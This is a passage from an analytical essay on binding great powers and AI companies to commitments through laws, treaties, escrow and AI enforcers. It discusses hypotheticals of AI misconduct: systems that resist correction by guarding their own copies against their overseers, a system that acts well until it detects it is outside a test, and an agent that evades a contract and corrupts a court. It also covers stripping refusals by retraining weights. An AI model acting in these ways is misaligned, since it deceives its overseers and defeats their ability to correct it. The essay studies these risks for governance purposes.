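Legislation would make promises enforceable. Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the pace of development. Regulators could block a model's release or even its training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. Within one country, such a law would solve the problem of one company pausing alone, because its competitors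 would have to stop too. It would not bind the government that passed it, or other countries.

### Sharing income without sharing control

Proposals to share the benefits of AI between countries differ in what they would share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from them. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the United Nations' advisory body on AI proposed a global fund, mainly to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and models. None of these necessarily gives anyone a say in what the leading companies or governments do.

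OpenAI's history shows that a party's share of a company's income can differ greatly from its control over the company. Microsoft was entitled to a share of the profits but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation now holds only about a quarter of the shares but formally controls the whole company. A country could likewise receive a fixed dividend from an American AI company for decades without having any influence over it.

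By Moorhouse's numbers, sharing income could reduce the winner's utility only slightly. With logarithmic utility, a winner that gives away 1,000 of its 10,000 units loses about 1% of its utility (from 4 to 3.95), while a loser that goes from 1 unit to 1,001 gains about as much as it would by going from 1,001 to a million. The winner would also gain very little by breaking its promise, so a modest concern for its reputation or conscience might be enough to keep it paying. A winner that valued every unit equally would lose a tenth of its utility by sharing.

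Some control over the AI systems would protect recipients better than a promise of income. A winner can stop paying whenever it likes, but recipients who shared control could make it continue. For the same reason, a leader would be much less willing to give up control. A promise of income alone might satisfy a rival that fears poverty, but it would not satisfy one that fears for its independence.

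The companies' own pledges mostly concern access. In his principles, Altman opposes a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and promises to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* similarly rejects the concentration of power among a few companies, governments or individuals. But billions of people can use a system without having any say over how its owner trains it. Altman also writes that democratic processes, rather than laboratories alone, should settle key decisions about AI, but he names no process.

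### How the pledges have fared

| Pledge | Who could change it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a safety-minded rival close to AGI (2018) | OpenAI | Still in the Charter in June 2026, missing from the April 2026 principles |
| Cap on OpenAI investors' returns (2019) | OpenAI, under pressure from investors | Abandoned in the 2025 restructuring |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI, subject to two attorneys general | Formally kept |
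| Anthropic will pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | Anthropic | Narrowed in February 2026 |
| Embedded outside evaluators (2026) | Each company for itself | In place at Anthropic since October, promised by OpenAI |
| White House Accord (2026) | Each signatory | Voluntary, signed in September |

Companies abandoned or narrowed two pledges, the profit cap and the unconditional pause, both of which would have become a disadvantage in a close race. The only pledge with a legal deadline was met, though barely. This pattern fits the view that near-equal rivals need someone else to hold them to their promises, but six cases are too few to show it, and half of them are less than two years old. The promise to assist a rival has lasted longest, perhaps because nothing has ever tested it.

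Changing a promise is not always a failure. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, and calls that worry misplaced. If the company had bound itself in 2019 never to release such models, it would have locked in a mistake. Anthropic could similarly argue that an unconditional pause would only have left the frontier to less careful companies. But a company that has yielded to its investors will give much the same explanation as one that has learned something, and outsiders need something like embedded evaluators to tell them apart.

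The evidence is thinnest for leaders. Anthropic's revised policy implies that a company with a comfortable lead can hold back, but that doesn't give it a reason to. Taken literally, the policy would restrict a dominant company the most, because its lead would always be significant. But its rivals could no longer hold it to the policy, and Anthropic has already rewritten the policy on its own.

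## Proposals for AI systems that hold powers to their word

Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause because the company itself wrote the promise, interpreted it and decided whether to keep it. Some researchers suggest that AI systems could take over that decision and carry out a commitment even if the party that made the commitment changed its mind. No government is known to have built such a system. Whether one would bind anybody depends largely on who could check how it works, and on who could retrain it or switch it off.

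### A constitution with its own guardians

MacAskill describes how a single dominant power could do this in four steps:

1. The power trains an AGI to understand a constitution, however complicated, and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that system the means of enforcement. The system might run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that do not, and refer disputes to the system.
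3. It stores copies of the trained system in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether the working systems, which change as they learn, still have the goal they started with.

He compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them directly.

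Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who proposed the plan, discuss at length how to tell drift from learning. A system that enforces a constitution for centuries has to learn about new technologies, and this could change its values. The stored original has not changed, but it can't judge a new situation until someone explains it, and the explanation might sway it. The three would therefore wake many copies of the original, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and treat verdicts that depended on the order as a warning. They would also show an untouched copy a faithful summary of how an experienced one now reasons. If the untouched copy objected that this reasoning broke a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced copy would probably have drifted.

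A vote among copies would remove most random errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least two have drifted is about 0.03%. A vote does not help if the same misleading experience has changed all three, so the proposal also calls for supervisors that see less of the troublesome material than the systems they supervise.

The institution must also be able to stop anyone from overthrowing it. An extreme method would be to assign one AI to watch each person. At 2022 prices, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person watched, which is around six times world output per head. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade in the past, and a hundredfold fall would bring the cost to about 6% of today's output. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much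 less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution mainly has to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or escaping into space.

They are confident that goals can be stored and a dominant institution defended, and somewhat less sure that people can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. They think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless it meets aliens, and that the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

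These claims are about what is feasible, with only brief discussion of whether anyone would build such an institution. MacAskill is more willing to forecast, and thinks it "reasonably likely" that a global hegemon will arise in the decades after AGI.

Only the dominant power's engineers and other AI systems would inspect such a system. If the power binds itself because it fears its successors, this may not matter much, since it has no one to deceive and wants the system to work. The danger would come from insiders, such as an engineer who secretly trained the system to obey one faction. If the constitution also made promises to other countries, those countries would have to take the promises on trust.

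Hobbes's objection returns if the ruler can still retrain the system, because the constitution then lasts only as long as the ruler wants. To bind itself, the power would have to let the system guard its own stored copies, even against the ruler. The system might still be vulnerable to hackers. Cybersecurity is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main uncertainty about defending such an institution, because an attack that would do limited damage in a divided world might cause worldwide damage where power is centralised.

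### One treaty for two armies

MacAskill says two countries could do much the same with a treaty. They would also need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read a trained system's goals from its internal workings.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, propose that a government's AI agents should follow its instructions loyally but refuse any action that would break a designated treaty. The treaty might forbid them to attack the other side's critical infrastructure, support a coup or carry out AI research faster than people can control. The agents would not need to punish anyone, because they would refuse to help their own government cheat.

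Without such limits, AI agents could undermine agreements that people made before advanced AI existed. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their future profits so that neither has to rush. One company later deploys an agent to enrich its shareholders. The agent sets up a separate business and pays the shareholders directly, so the money never passes through the company and its partner has nothing to claim. The agent might also corrupt the court that hears the complaint. A company that foresaw these risks would not sign the agreement.

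Human employees might refuse to take part in such a scheme for fear of prison. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that an AI agent built only to do what its owner wants would lack that fear. They add that lawsuits and prosecutions already restrain governments less than they restrain private parties, partly because officials have legal immunity and may expect pardons. An agent that refuses illegal orders would prevent the breach in the first place.

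Rivals could inspect each other's systems, but a government will hesitate to let an adversary examine the software that runs its army. Maas and Olasunkanmi call this a trade-off between security and transparency. Treaty-following agents could ease the trade-off if inspectors only had to confirm how a government had built its agents, not watch everything it did with them. The two sides might also use an AI inspector that examined the secret material, reported whether it complied with the treaty, and then erased the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a related example, an AI system that becomes more trustworthy by committing to erase any private information it receives. Both governments would still have to trust the inspector.

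Watching a system's training might reveal more than examining the finished system. Leskelä suggests a party could train an AI delegate for one negotiation and let the other side see the details of the training. She doubts this would work for enforcement, which would probably require a more generally capable agent.

Either government could undo the arrangement alone by retraining its agents. According to Patell and Guest, anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply stop it from refusing certain requests. An inspection therefore shows only that the agents were loyal to the treaty on that day. To make the limit last, the two sides would need continuous monitoring or joint control of the weights.

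### Making a breach unprofitable

Rivals could also make cheating unprofitable. If the two powers grow in step, as Moorhouse suggests, each can punish small breaches by the other. He says this works only if each side can see the other's resources, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

Suppose each side gains 10 a year from the deal and the discount factor is 0.9. A side that cheats this year loses 10 in every later year, which is worth 90 today, so it will cheat only if the breach gains it more than 90. If the two powers grow in step, they may be able to keep the gain from any breach below that. If one of them could win everything with a secret breakthrough, the gain might be thousands, and the threat of losing the deal would not stop it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the loss would be worth only 10 today, so even a breach worth 11 would be tempting.

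Moorhouse suggests that each side might leave the other a way to disable its capabilities, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable. Either side would then need a much larger lead before breaking the agreement became worthwhile.

A threat to retaliate is weak if retaliating would hurt the victim further without restoring what it lost. Suppose a power would gain 300 by breaking an agreement and lose 500 if the victim retaliated. If it thinks the victim is only 50% likely to retaliate, it gains 50 on average by cheating. If the victim has handed the decision to an AI system that is certain to retaliate, it loses 200 by cheating.

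Moorhouse compares AI systems that enforce commitments with the Soviet system for launching a nuclear strike automatically, but expects AI to match its response to the size of the breach. That would also limit the harm from false alarms. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year has about a 26% chance of at least one over thirty years. A government that kept the power to cancel the response could prevent most such accidents, but its rival would then doubt the threat.

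Each government could also give an AI system the power to damage that government's assets if the government broke the deal. The other side would have to verify that the system worked as described, so secrecy would be as much of a problem as it is with the deal itself.

Automatic enforcers can also do harm when they work as designed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that they could leave no recourse in a crisis and make extortion and brinkmanship easier. A system that always punishes a broken treaty could as easily punish a refusal to pay tribute. Anyone able to build such a system could join the race to commit first that Kokotajlo describes.

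### An enforcer that both sides build

The United States and China could also create an impartial military force, controlled by AI and strong enough to deter either from breaking the agreement. In the past, states would have had a strong incentive to capture such a force, because whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. Moorhouse thinks AI might change this, since two governments that designed the system together could in principle make its motives easy to verify and very hard to tamper with.

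Of all the arrangements between rivals, joint construction would give both sides the best view of what was being built, but a hidden flaw would also matter most. A government that planted a flaw, or was the only one to discover it, might gain control of the strongest army in the world. The two governments could dismantle the force together if they had kept the power to do so. If they had built it to resist both of them, they might be unable to dismantle it even if they agreed to.

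Moorhouse also suggests that the powers could gradually merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. He cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop frontier AI jointly. A joint project would leave each government with fewer systems of its own to hide, but each would still have to check that the others had no separate project.

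He thinks officials may find the most promising methods too strange or untested to rely on. If rivals make their deals early, nobody will have much practice with these methods.

How much enforcement an agreement needs also depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Some proposals for a ban on superintelligence assume that states would have to be ready to use military force against violators. Katzke and Futerman think this is probably unnecessary if, as they argue, the race is a trust dilemma that inspections could resolve. Their argument doesn't apply to a deal about dividing future resources, in which each side would prefer to take everything if it safely could.

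### Security for a leader's promise

A rising leader can't rely on its rival to retaliate later, so it has to put the limits or penalties in place before it becomes dominant. Patell and Guest consider four ways for the United States to do this.

| Measure | How it would work | Who could check it | How the United States might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Developers train AI systems to respect other countries' independence | Foreign inspectors with access to the systems | Retrain the systems or build others |
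| Computing hardware in escrow | A foreign jurisdiction holds American AI chips and can seize or destroy them after an attack on a rival | The jurisdiction that holds the chips | Seize the chips at the moment of attack |
| Active shields | Weapons fire only if they detect an attack on the United States | Foreign inspectors with access to the weapons | Fool the sensors or keep ordinary weapons too |
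| Automatic penalties | A device locks or destroys key American assets if it detects an American first strike | Foreign inspectors with access to the device | Hide the strike or build assets that the device can't reach |

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. In writing one, developers could draw on commitments to respect sovereignty that the United States has already made in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Even a specification that officials could easily bypass would give rivals some evidence of American intentions. That evidence would be stronger if the government had to use a public process to change the text, and if auditors examined any system from which someone had removed the commitments.

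Developers could also try to keep certain abilities out of their systems, perhaps with controls built into the chips. Those controls may take several years to develop, and a system that knows nothing about weapons might still make scientific discoveries that lead to them. A full guarantee might therefore have to restrict research that could also produce medicines.

Escrow means that an independent party holds something valuable until the owner has kept a promise. If the agreement set a date for returning the assets, an aggressive leader could wait until then before attacking. Chips avoid this problem because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and use them remotely. Losing them could also be a penalty that grows with the economy. If the United States always kept 30% of its chips abroad, that share would remain at risk however rich the country became, whereas a fixed sum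 would soon become trivial. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

To get the chips back by force, the United States would have to overrun its rival and the escrow site at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. But in the game-theoretic model, the deposit must be worth at least as much as dominance, and probably no government would risk that much.

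The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea of active shields in 1987. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches by individuals, but these leave the government free to fire. An active shield would have to restrain the government itself and resist deception from both sides. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, while an adversary might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would also have an incentive to argue for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler rule may be easier to agree on, such as one that disables a missile when it enters another country's airspace. The missile would then need to detect only its own location, not who started the war.

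Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent for automatic penalties. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, so even an automatic rule depended on governments to apply it. A device that could cut the power to military data centres would not need governments to cooperate. It would have to be very hard to fool, because someone could fake an American attack to trigger it and disable American defences.

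Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, shields or automatic penalties today, and say it is far from obvious that the country should. A country that became good at binding itself might also face pressure to make less reasonable promises. The leading power has the strongest reason to admit inspectors while its rivals can still attack it. Once it is dominant, it can expel the inspectors, so the devices must keep working without them.

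### Hidden systems and successors

A rival would have to verify that the American AI systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to attack it, and that the United States has no dangerous systems it doesn't know about. The second is harder, because inspectors can't examine a system they don't know exists. Patell and Guest suggest that inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres.

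Imperfect inspections could still be enough to keep a rival from attacking. In the earlier example of their signalling game, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that the leader will overrun it. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that the United States has a hidden system and will use it to do so. If inspectors would find such a system 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 8% and the rival waits. If they would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 26%, and the rival still attacks.

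A government could also keep its word with one generation of AI and use that generation to develop another without the limits. Patell and Guest suggest a possible solution in which each system would help build a successor only if the successor will have the same limits and require the same of its own successor. But if each generation had a 99% chance of passing on the limits intact, the limits would have only about a 60% chance of surviving fifty generations. With a 99.9% chance, that would rise to about 95%.

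An AI system that protects its limits from everyone would prevent its developers from correcting mistakes in its goals. It could also preserve badly chosen or malicious rules. A less drastic measure would be an automatic penalty for building unrestricted systems, so that the leader would lose existing assets if anyone detected the attempt.

A dominant power would find both problems easier. It could forbid everyone else to develop advanced AI, and it would presumably know about its own projects unless a faction concealed one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that such a power make each new system only slightly more capable than the systems that test it, and use many testers for each one.

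### Whether the systems would follow the text

All of these schemes except the simplest hardware locks require AI systems that reliably follow a document's instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues say that even the narrower task of making a system do what its owner intends is an unsolved technical problem. Patell and Guest note that users have often persuaded AI systems to do things the systems' developers had tried to prevent.

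Tests can miss the most dangerous failures. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss a system that behaves well until it sees something no tester could have shown it, such as the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody can yet factorise. Seeing those factors would prove to the system that it was no longer in a test. They suggest closely supervising a system whenever it meets an unprecedented input, and examining its internal workings for signs that it is trying to tell tests from reality.

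A loyal system would also have to interpret its treaty correctly. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that agents assess whether their plans are legal before acting. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this method, which assumes that an AI can reflect on a legal question and reach a decision. AI has improved rapidly at legal tasks. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades.

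An agent that scores well on tests still can't settle what a disputed treaty means. Participants in the workshop suggested that an agent might judge whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would decide, but great powers often accept no court with authority over their disputes. Their agents might then follow different readings of the same text in good faith, and each side might think the other was cheating. The designers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow the letter of a rule or its purpose. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider using the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or creating a special body to settle disputes. Rivals would have to agree on who sat on that body, and whoever controlled its rulings could change what the agents did without retraining them.

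Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution could probably solve the technical problem with enough time and investment. Human-level AI would be enough. The AI systems would not have to share the institution's values exactly, as long as they stopped every serious violation. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could prevent anyone from deploying a faster system without the safeguards.

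A dominant power could take its time building an AI system that kept its promises, but near-equal rivals or a rising leader might fall behind a less careful power if they did the same. The dominant power would therefore find such a system easiest to build, although it has the weakest reasons to promise other countries anything. Rivals would have to bind themselves before one of them pulled ahead, using whatever methods worked by then.

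## Which arrangement is hardest to revise later

Which arrangement people could most easily correct if it proved mistaken is a separate question from who could most easily build an AI enforcer. Suppose the major powers come to depend on one kind of AI worker, and thirty years later researchers find strong evidence that these workers suffer. Whether anyone could stop it would depend on whose agreement the change required and whether anyone was still free to object.

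| Arrangement | Who can change it | What that takes | Outside pressure that remains | Can anyone leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbound leader | The leader | One decision | None from rivals | Only with the leader's permission |
| Leader bound by an AI-enforced constitution | Whoever the constitution names, possibly nobody | Its amendment procedure, or defeating the enforcer | None from rivals | Only if the constitution allows it |
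| Leader that binds others but not itself | The leader | One decision, though its effects on people may be hard to undo | None from rivals, and subjects may be unable to object | Only with the leader's permission |
| Rivals under a treaty they can amend | All the parties together | Unanimous consent | Each rival's strength and example | A party can if the terms allow it or it accepts the penalty, and people may be able to move |
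| Rivals under a jointly built enforcer with no amendment clause | Nobody | Defeating the enforcer | Each rival's example, on matters the treaty leaves open | No party can, but people may be able to move |
| No treaty, but borders too strong to attack | Each power, within its own borders | One government's decision | Example and trade, but no threat of conquest | Each power is already independent, but it could keep its people in |

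A world constitution or a joint enforcer that nobody may amend is the hardest arrangement to revise. The joint enforcer would probably do less harm, since it enforces only what the powers wrote into their treaty. If the treaty divides territory and does not mention AI workers, each power could still free its own, while a world constitution might regulate AI workers everywhere. But a world constitution that people could amend by voting might be easier to change than a treaty between two hostile governments, so a usable amendment clause probably matters more than the number of powers that signed.

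It is harder to compare a leader who is free to change anything with rivals who need each other's consent.

### A leader who can change everything

A dominant power with no binding commitments could free the AI workers very quickly, because it would not have to persuade a foreign government or worry that a rival would keep using cheap labour and overtake it. Near-equal rivals would have that worry, much as AI companies do about pausing alone. A single leader might therefore find it easier to make some reforms that every power would like.

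A ruler who never has to hear an opposing view has less reason to change course, though MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might choose to give up power. He also expects dictators to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic than average. These points apply less if the dominant power is a democracy, where opposition parties and newspapers could keep criticising the government. But no foreign country could protect them if the government turned against them.

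Other countries have often changed governments that wanted to stay as they were. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. They also note that Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. No neighbour could affect a dominant power in these ways. But outside pressure does not always improve a country's values, since Japan's government presumably rearmed because it was afraid.

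A leader that binds others but not itself keeps the same freedom to change course, but it may lose the people who would tell it to. If it has designed its subjects to approve of the regime, for example, there may be nobody to ask whether AI workers suffer, and the leader may see no reason to change a policy it could reverse in a day.

### Why treaties are slow to change

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term "veto player" for a person or group whose agreement a change requires. He argues that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises, their aims move further apart, and each becomes more united internally. An unbound leader is the only veto player, while a treaty that two countries must amend together has two.

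Suppose a treaty puts 20% of each power's computing under joint inspection, and each power prefers figures closer to its own ideal. If one power's ideal is 30% and the other's is 60%, both would accept any increase up to 40%. If the second power's ideal is 10% instead, one of them would object to any change, so the figure stays at 20%. Two powers with identical aims could change the figure as freely as a single power could.

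Antarctica's rules are hard to change because many countries have a veto. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, and 29 countries now govern it by consensus. Evan Bloom's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* describes their 2026 meeting in Hiroshima. Most countries wanted to give special protection to emperor penguins, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature had recently listed as endangered, but China and Russia opposed it. The meeting also produced no new rules on tourism, and India objected to giving Türkiye a vote. If each of the 29 countries independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 5% of the time. Bloom, a former American diplomat, still thinks the foundation is sound because the treaties keep the peace and let scientists work.

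Politicians sometimes respond to a veto by removing it. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that institutions that can block legislation, such as upper houses of parliament, were more likely to be weakened or abolished the more restrictive they were, unless their membership consistently resembled that of the lower house. Denmark abolished its upper house in 1953. A country can similarly escape a treaty veto by withdrawing, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but a jointly built enforcer might prevent that.

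### How often reform would happen

Suppose each power has a 30% chance of favouring a particular reform, such as freeing AI workers, whatever the others think.

| Number of powers | Chance that all favour it | Chance that at least one favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 66% |

Each additional party to a treaty that sets one rule for everybody makes reform much rarer, whereas adding powers that each decide for their own territory makes it more likely that at least one of them reforms. A treaty's effect on later revision therefore depends heavily on how much it covers.

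Separate territories do not increase the average amount of reform. If the powers are equal in size, the expected share of the world that reforms is 30% in every case. A single leader reforms everywhere or nowhere, while three powers often produce a mixture. A mixture makes it more likely that at least one power shows that the reform works, which is worth more if the others are willing to learn from it.

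The result also depends on whether the powers reconsider. If each has a fresh 30% chance of favouring the reform every decade, a single leader has an 83% chance of adopting it within fifty years, while three powers that must all agree in the same decade have only a 13% chance. This is the strongest argument for the unbound leader. But if the leader never reconsiders, because it never hears an objection or has fixed its own preferences, its chance stays at 30%.

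Real governments would not decide independently, because new evidence that AI workers suffer would reach all of them, and one might copy another. Suppose the three powers all reach the same view half the time and decide separately the other half. The chance of unanimous reform rises from 2.7% to about 16%, and the chance that at least one reforms falls from 66% to about 48%. Close agreement makes vetoes less of an obstacle but removes much of the benefit of having several powers.

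Rivalry can also hinder reform, since a government may oppose a change because its rival proposed it or because it fears falling behind. One power might compensate another for its consent, but every party with a veto then has a reason to hold out for more.

The same arithmetic applies to good and bad changes. If AI workers already had legal protection, and each of three powers had a 30% chance of wanting to remove it, requiring all three to agree would preserve it more than 97% of the time. A veto is most useful when the existing rules are good, but negotiators who settle those rules just before an intelligence explosion would have little reason to think they are.

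### What several systems would be worth

Moorhouse thinks that even two surviving systems would be much better than one, because people could compare them, each would face some competition, and the two could trade. By trade he partly means moral trade, in which parties with different values each give up something they care about less. If one power mainly wanted to protect planets with native life, and the other wanted to settle as many planets as possible, the first could exchange its barren planets for the second's living ones. Both would think the future had improved.

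Moorhouse calculates that a party which cares mostly about one possible future can at most double its resources in that future by trading with a partner of equal size, because the partner has no more to trade. In a large market, the gain could be many times greater. Most of the benefit from variety might therefore require far more independent groups than the United States and China.

Variety would also protect bad systems. If one of three equal powers refused to free its AI workers, a third of all such workers might go on suffering indefinitely, whereas a single well-meaning leader could free them all. Someone who thinks this suffering would be an enormous wrong might reasonably prefer to gamble on one leader, but someone unsure which values are right has more reason to want several systems, since a single leader might refuse to free any of the workers.

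A possible middle course is to agree only on what to rule out. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that people start drafting a list of exclusions now. Candidates include immortal sadistic rulers, forced immortality, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. Even these may turn out to be less obvious than they seem, according to the post. A short list would let each power decide most questions for itself, but somebody would have to enforce the list inside every power's territory.

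### Borders that nobody can attack

International relations scholars call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage for a while, until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, particularly between star systems. If defenders still had the advantage once nearly all technology had been discovered, no new weapon would change that.

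Powers with unbreakable borders would not need a treaty to stay independent, and each could free its AI workers without asking anyone. But the division of territory would be very hard to correct, since a power that started with too much could keep it. How territory was first allocated would therefore matter a great deal. If powers could keep whatever they reached first, the strongest at that moment would take the most, while an auction would favour the richest.

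MacAskill thinks this moment could arrive surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. But first building the equipment to capture that much energy could take much longer, and the estimate does not show that defenders would have the advantage once the spacecraft arrived.

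Strong borders would also stop other powers from intervening if a government mistreated its people or its AI workers. Those powers could only stop trading with it and take in anyone who escaped. For the same reason, a power that promised to meet minimum standards inside its borders could later break the promise with little to fear. To prevent this, the powers would have to install an enforcer in each territory while they could still reach it.

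### Holding power ten years at a time

A leader who never decides to rule for ever could also become impossible to remove. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. In that time they find ways to stay for another twenty, and during those twenty they find ways to stay for another forty. He calls the point at which this process can sustain itself "lock-in escape velocity".

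Whether leaders can keep power indefinitely depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. They would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stayed at 10% in each of these lengthening periods, they would eventually lose power, but they would still have about a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

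None of this requires a promise, only that the leaders at each stage want to remain in charge a little longer. MacAskill points out that almost any goal gives them a reason to, since power helps people protect whatever they value. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a dominant group would not need to start with all the necessary technology or know what it wanted to preserve. It might set up surveillance to stop people from making biological weapons, then find that using the same system against its opponents takes little extra effort. Leaders who avoid formal commitments to keep future options open could therefore still end up eliminating those options.

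Rivals could also extend a treaty step by step. A treaty that bans one weapon needs inspectors, and governments could later give those inspectors other rules to enforce. But every party would have to approve each extension, so the veto that slows reform would also slow entrenchment.

The argument assumes that leaders can keep lowering the risk, and many have failed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recall that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so it could not fall that way. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders may even have done so for some of their values, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its new institutions on liberal ideas. Nobody could have known that in 1787, so people living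 through such a moment might easily fail to notice it.

### Deals that expire

An expiry date is a simple way to limit the damage from a bad agreement. Moorhouse suggests that two powers could first divide only the resources likely to be useful within about twenty years, then negotiate over the rest near the end of that time. This would protect them if their values changed, or if their officials had relied on AI advice they did not fully understand.

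One side may have grown much stronger by the time an agreement lapses. Suppose the two powers in Moorhouse's example split the 10,000 units evenly, and their agreement lapses when one side has a 90% chance of winning everything. If each then got the minimum it would accept plus half of what was left after both minimums, the stronger side would get about 6,990 and the weaker about 3,010. At 99%, they would get about 9,560 and 440. Renegotiation favours the stronger side because it has less to fear if the talks fail.

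When they make the first deal, neither side knows which of them will be stronger later. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of getting 6,990 or 3,010 units is worth as much as a guaranteed 4,590. A deal that can be renegotiated is therefore worth about 8% less to each side than a permanent deal that guarantees 5,000. If both expect one side to reach 99%, the gamble is worth only about 2,050, or nearly 60% less than the permanent deal. The two sides lose little by keeping an agreement short as a precaution when the balance of power will barely change before it ends, but AI may change that balance completely in much less than twenty years.

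Moorhouse also warns that both sides might race to be in the strongest position when the deal expires, and that it might collapse early as a result. The rule for what happens if talks fail would affect how strong this temptation is. If the old terms lapse, the stronger side can gain by walking out. If they continue until both sides agree on new ones, the weaker side can protect itself by refusing any change, but this restores the veto that the expiry date was supposed to remove. The parties could instead fix their shares permanently and renegotiate only the common rules on how to use them. Moorhouse suggests something similar when he says that early deals could settle who owns resources without settling what the owners do with them.

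In 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal hastily agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. *Carving up the future* points out that they had no maps of the Americas, and that Columbus believed he had reached Asia. Portuguese settlers later moved far west of the line, and in 1750 Spain agreed to revise the division in a new treaty that let Portugal keep most of the land they had occupied. The people who already lived there had no say in either treaty.

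### Caps and cancellation

Moorhouse suggests that a society could forbid individuals to pledge more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, which would limit how much anyone could lose in a bad bargain. One of his reasons is Russia's experience in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

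If states adopted a similar cap, they could keep much of the benefit of a larger deal. In Moorhouse's example, promising the loser only a tenth of the prize would be worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units or so, compared with 5,000 for an even split. But the winner would still be dominant, so a capped deal would protect the loser from poverty without keeping the two powers similar in strength.

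The parties could also agree to cancel the deal if an AI system they chose in advance later judged the deal a mistake, given what they could have known when they signed. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, but seldom for bad judgment alone. Moorhouse thinks AI could help judges apply a broader standard fairly, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell a real mistake from regret about the result.

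In a deal between rival powers, the winner would have the most to regret. Cancelling the deal after one side had pulled ahead would leave the other with nothing, as if an insurer had cancelled a policy after the fire. A safer clause would replace the original terms with a fallback that the parties had already agreed on, such as a smaller guaranteed share for the loser. Both sides would still have to trust the system that decided whether the fallback applied, and a winner strong enough to ignore its decision might act before it was made.

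### The Antarctic precedent

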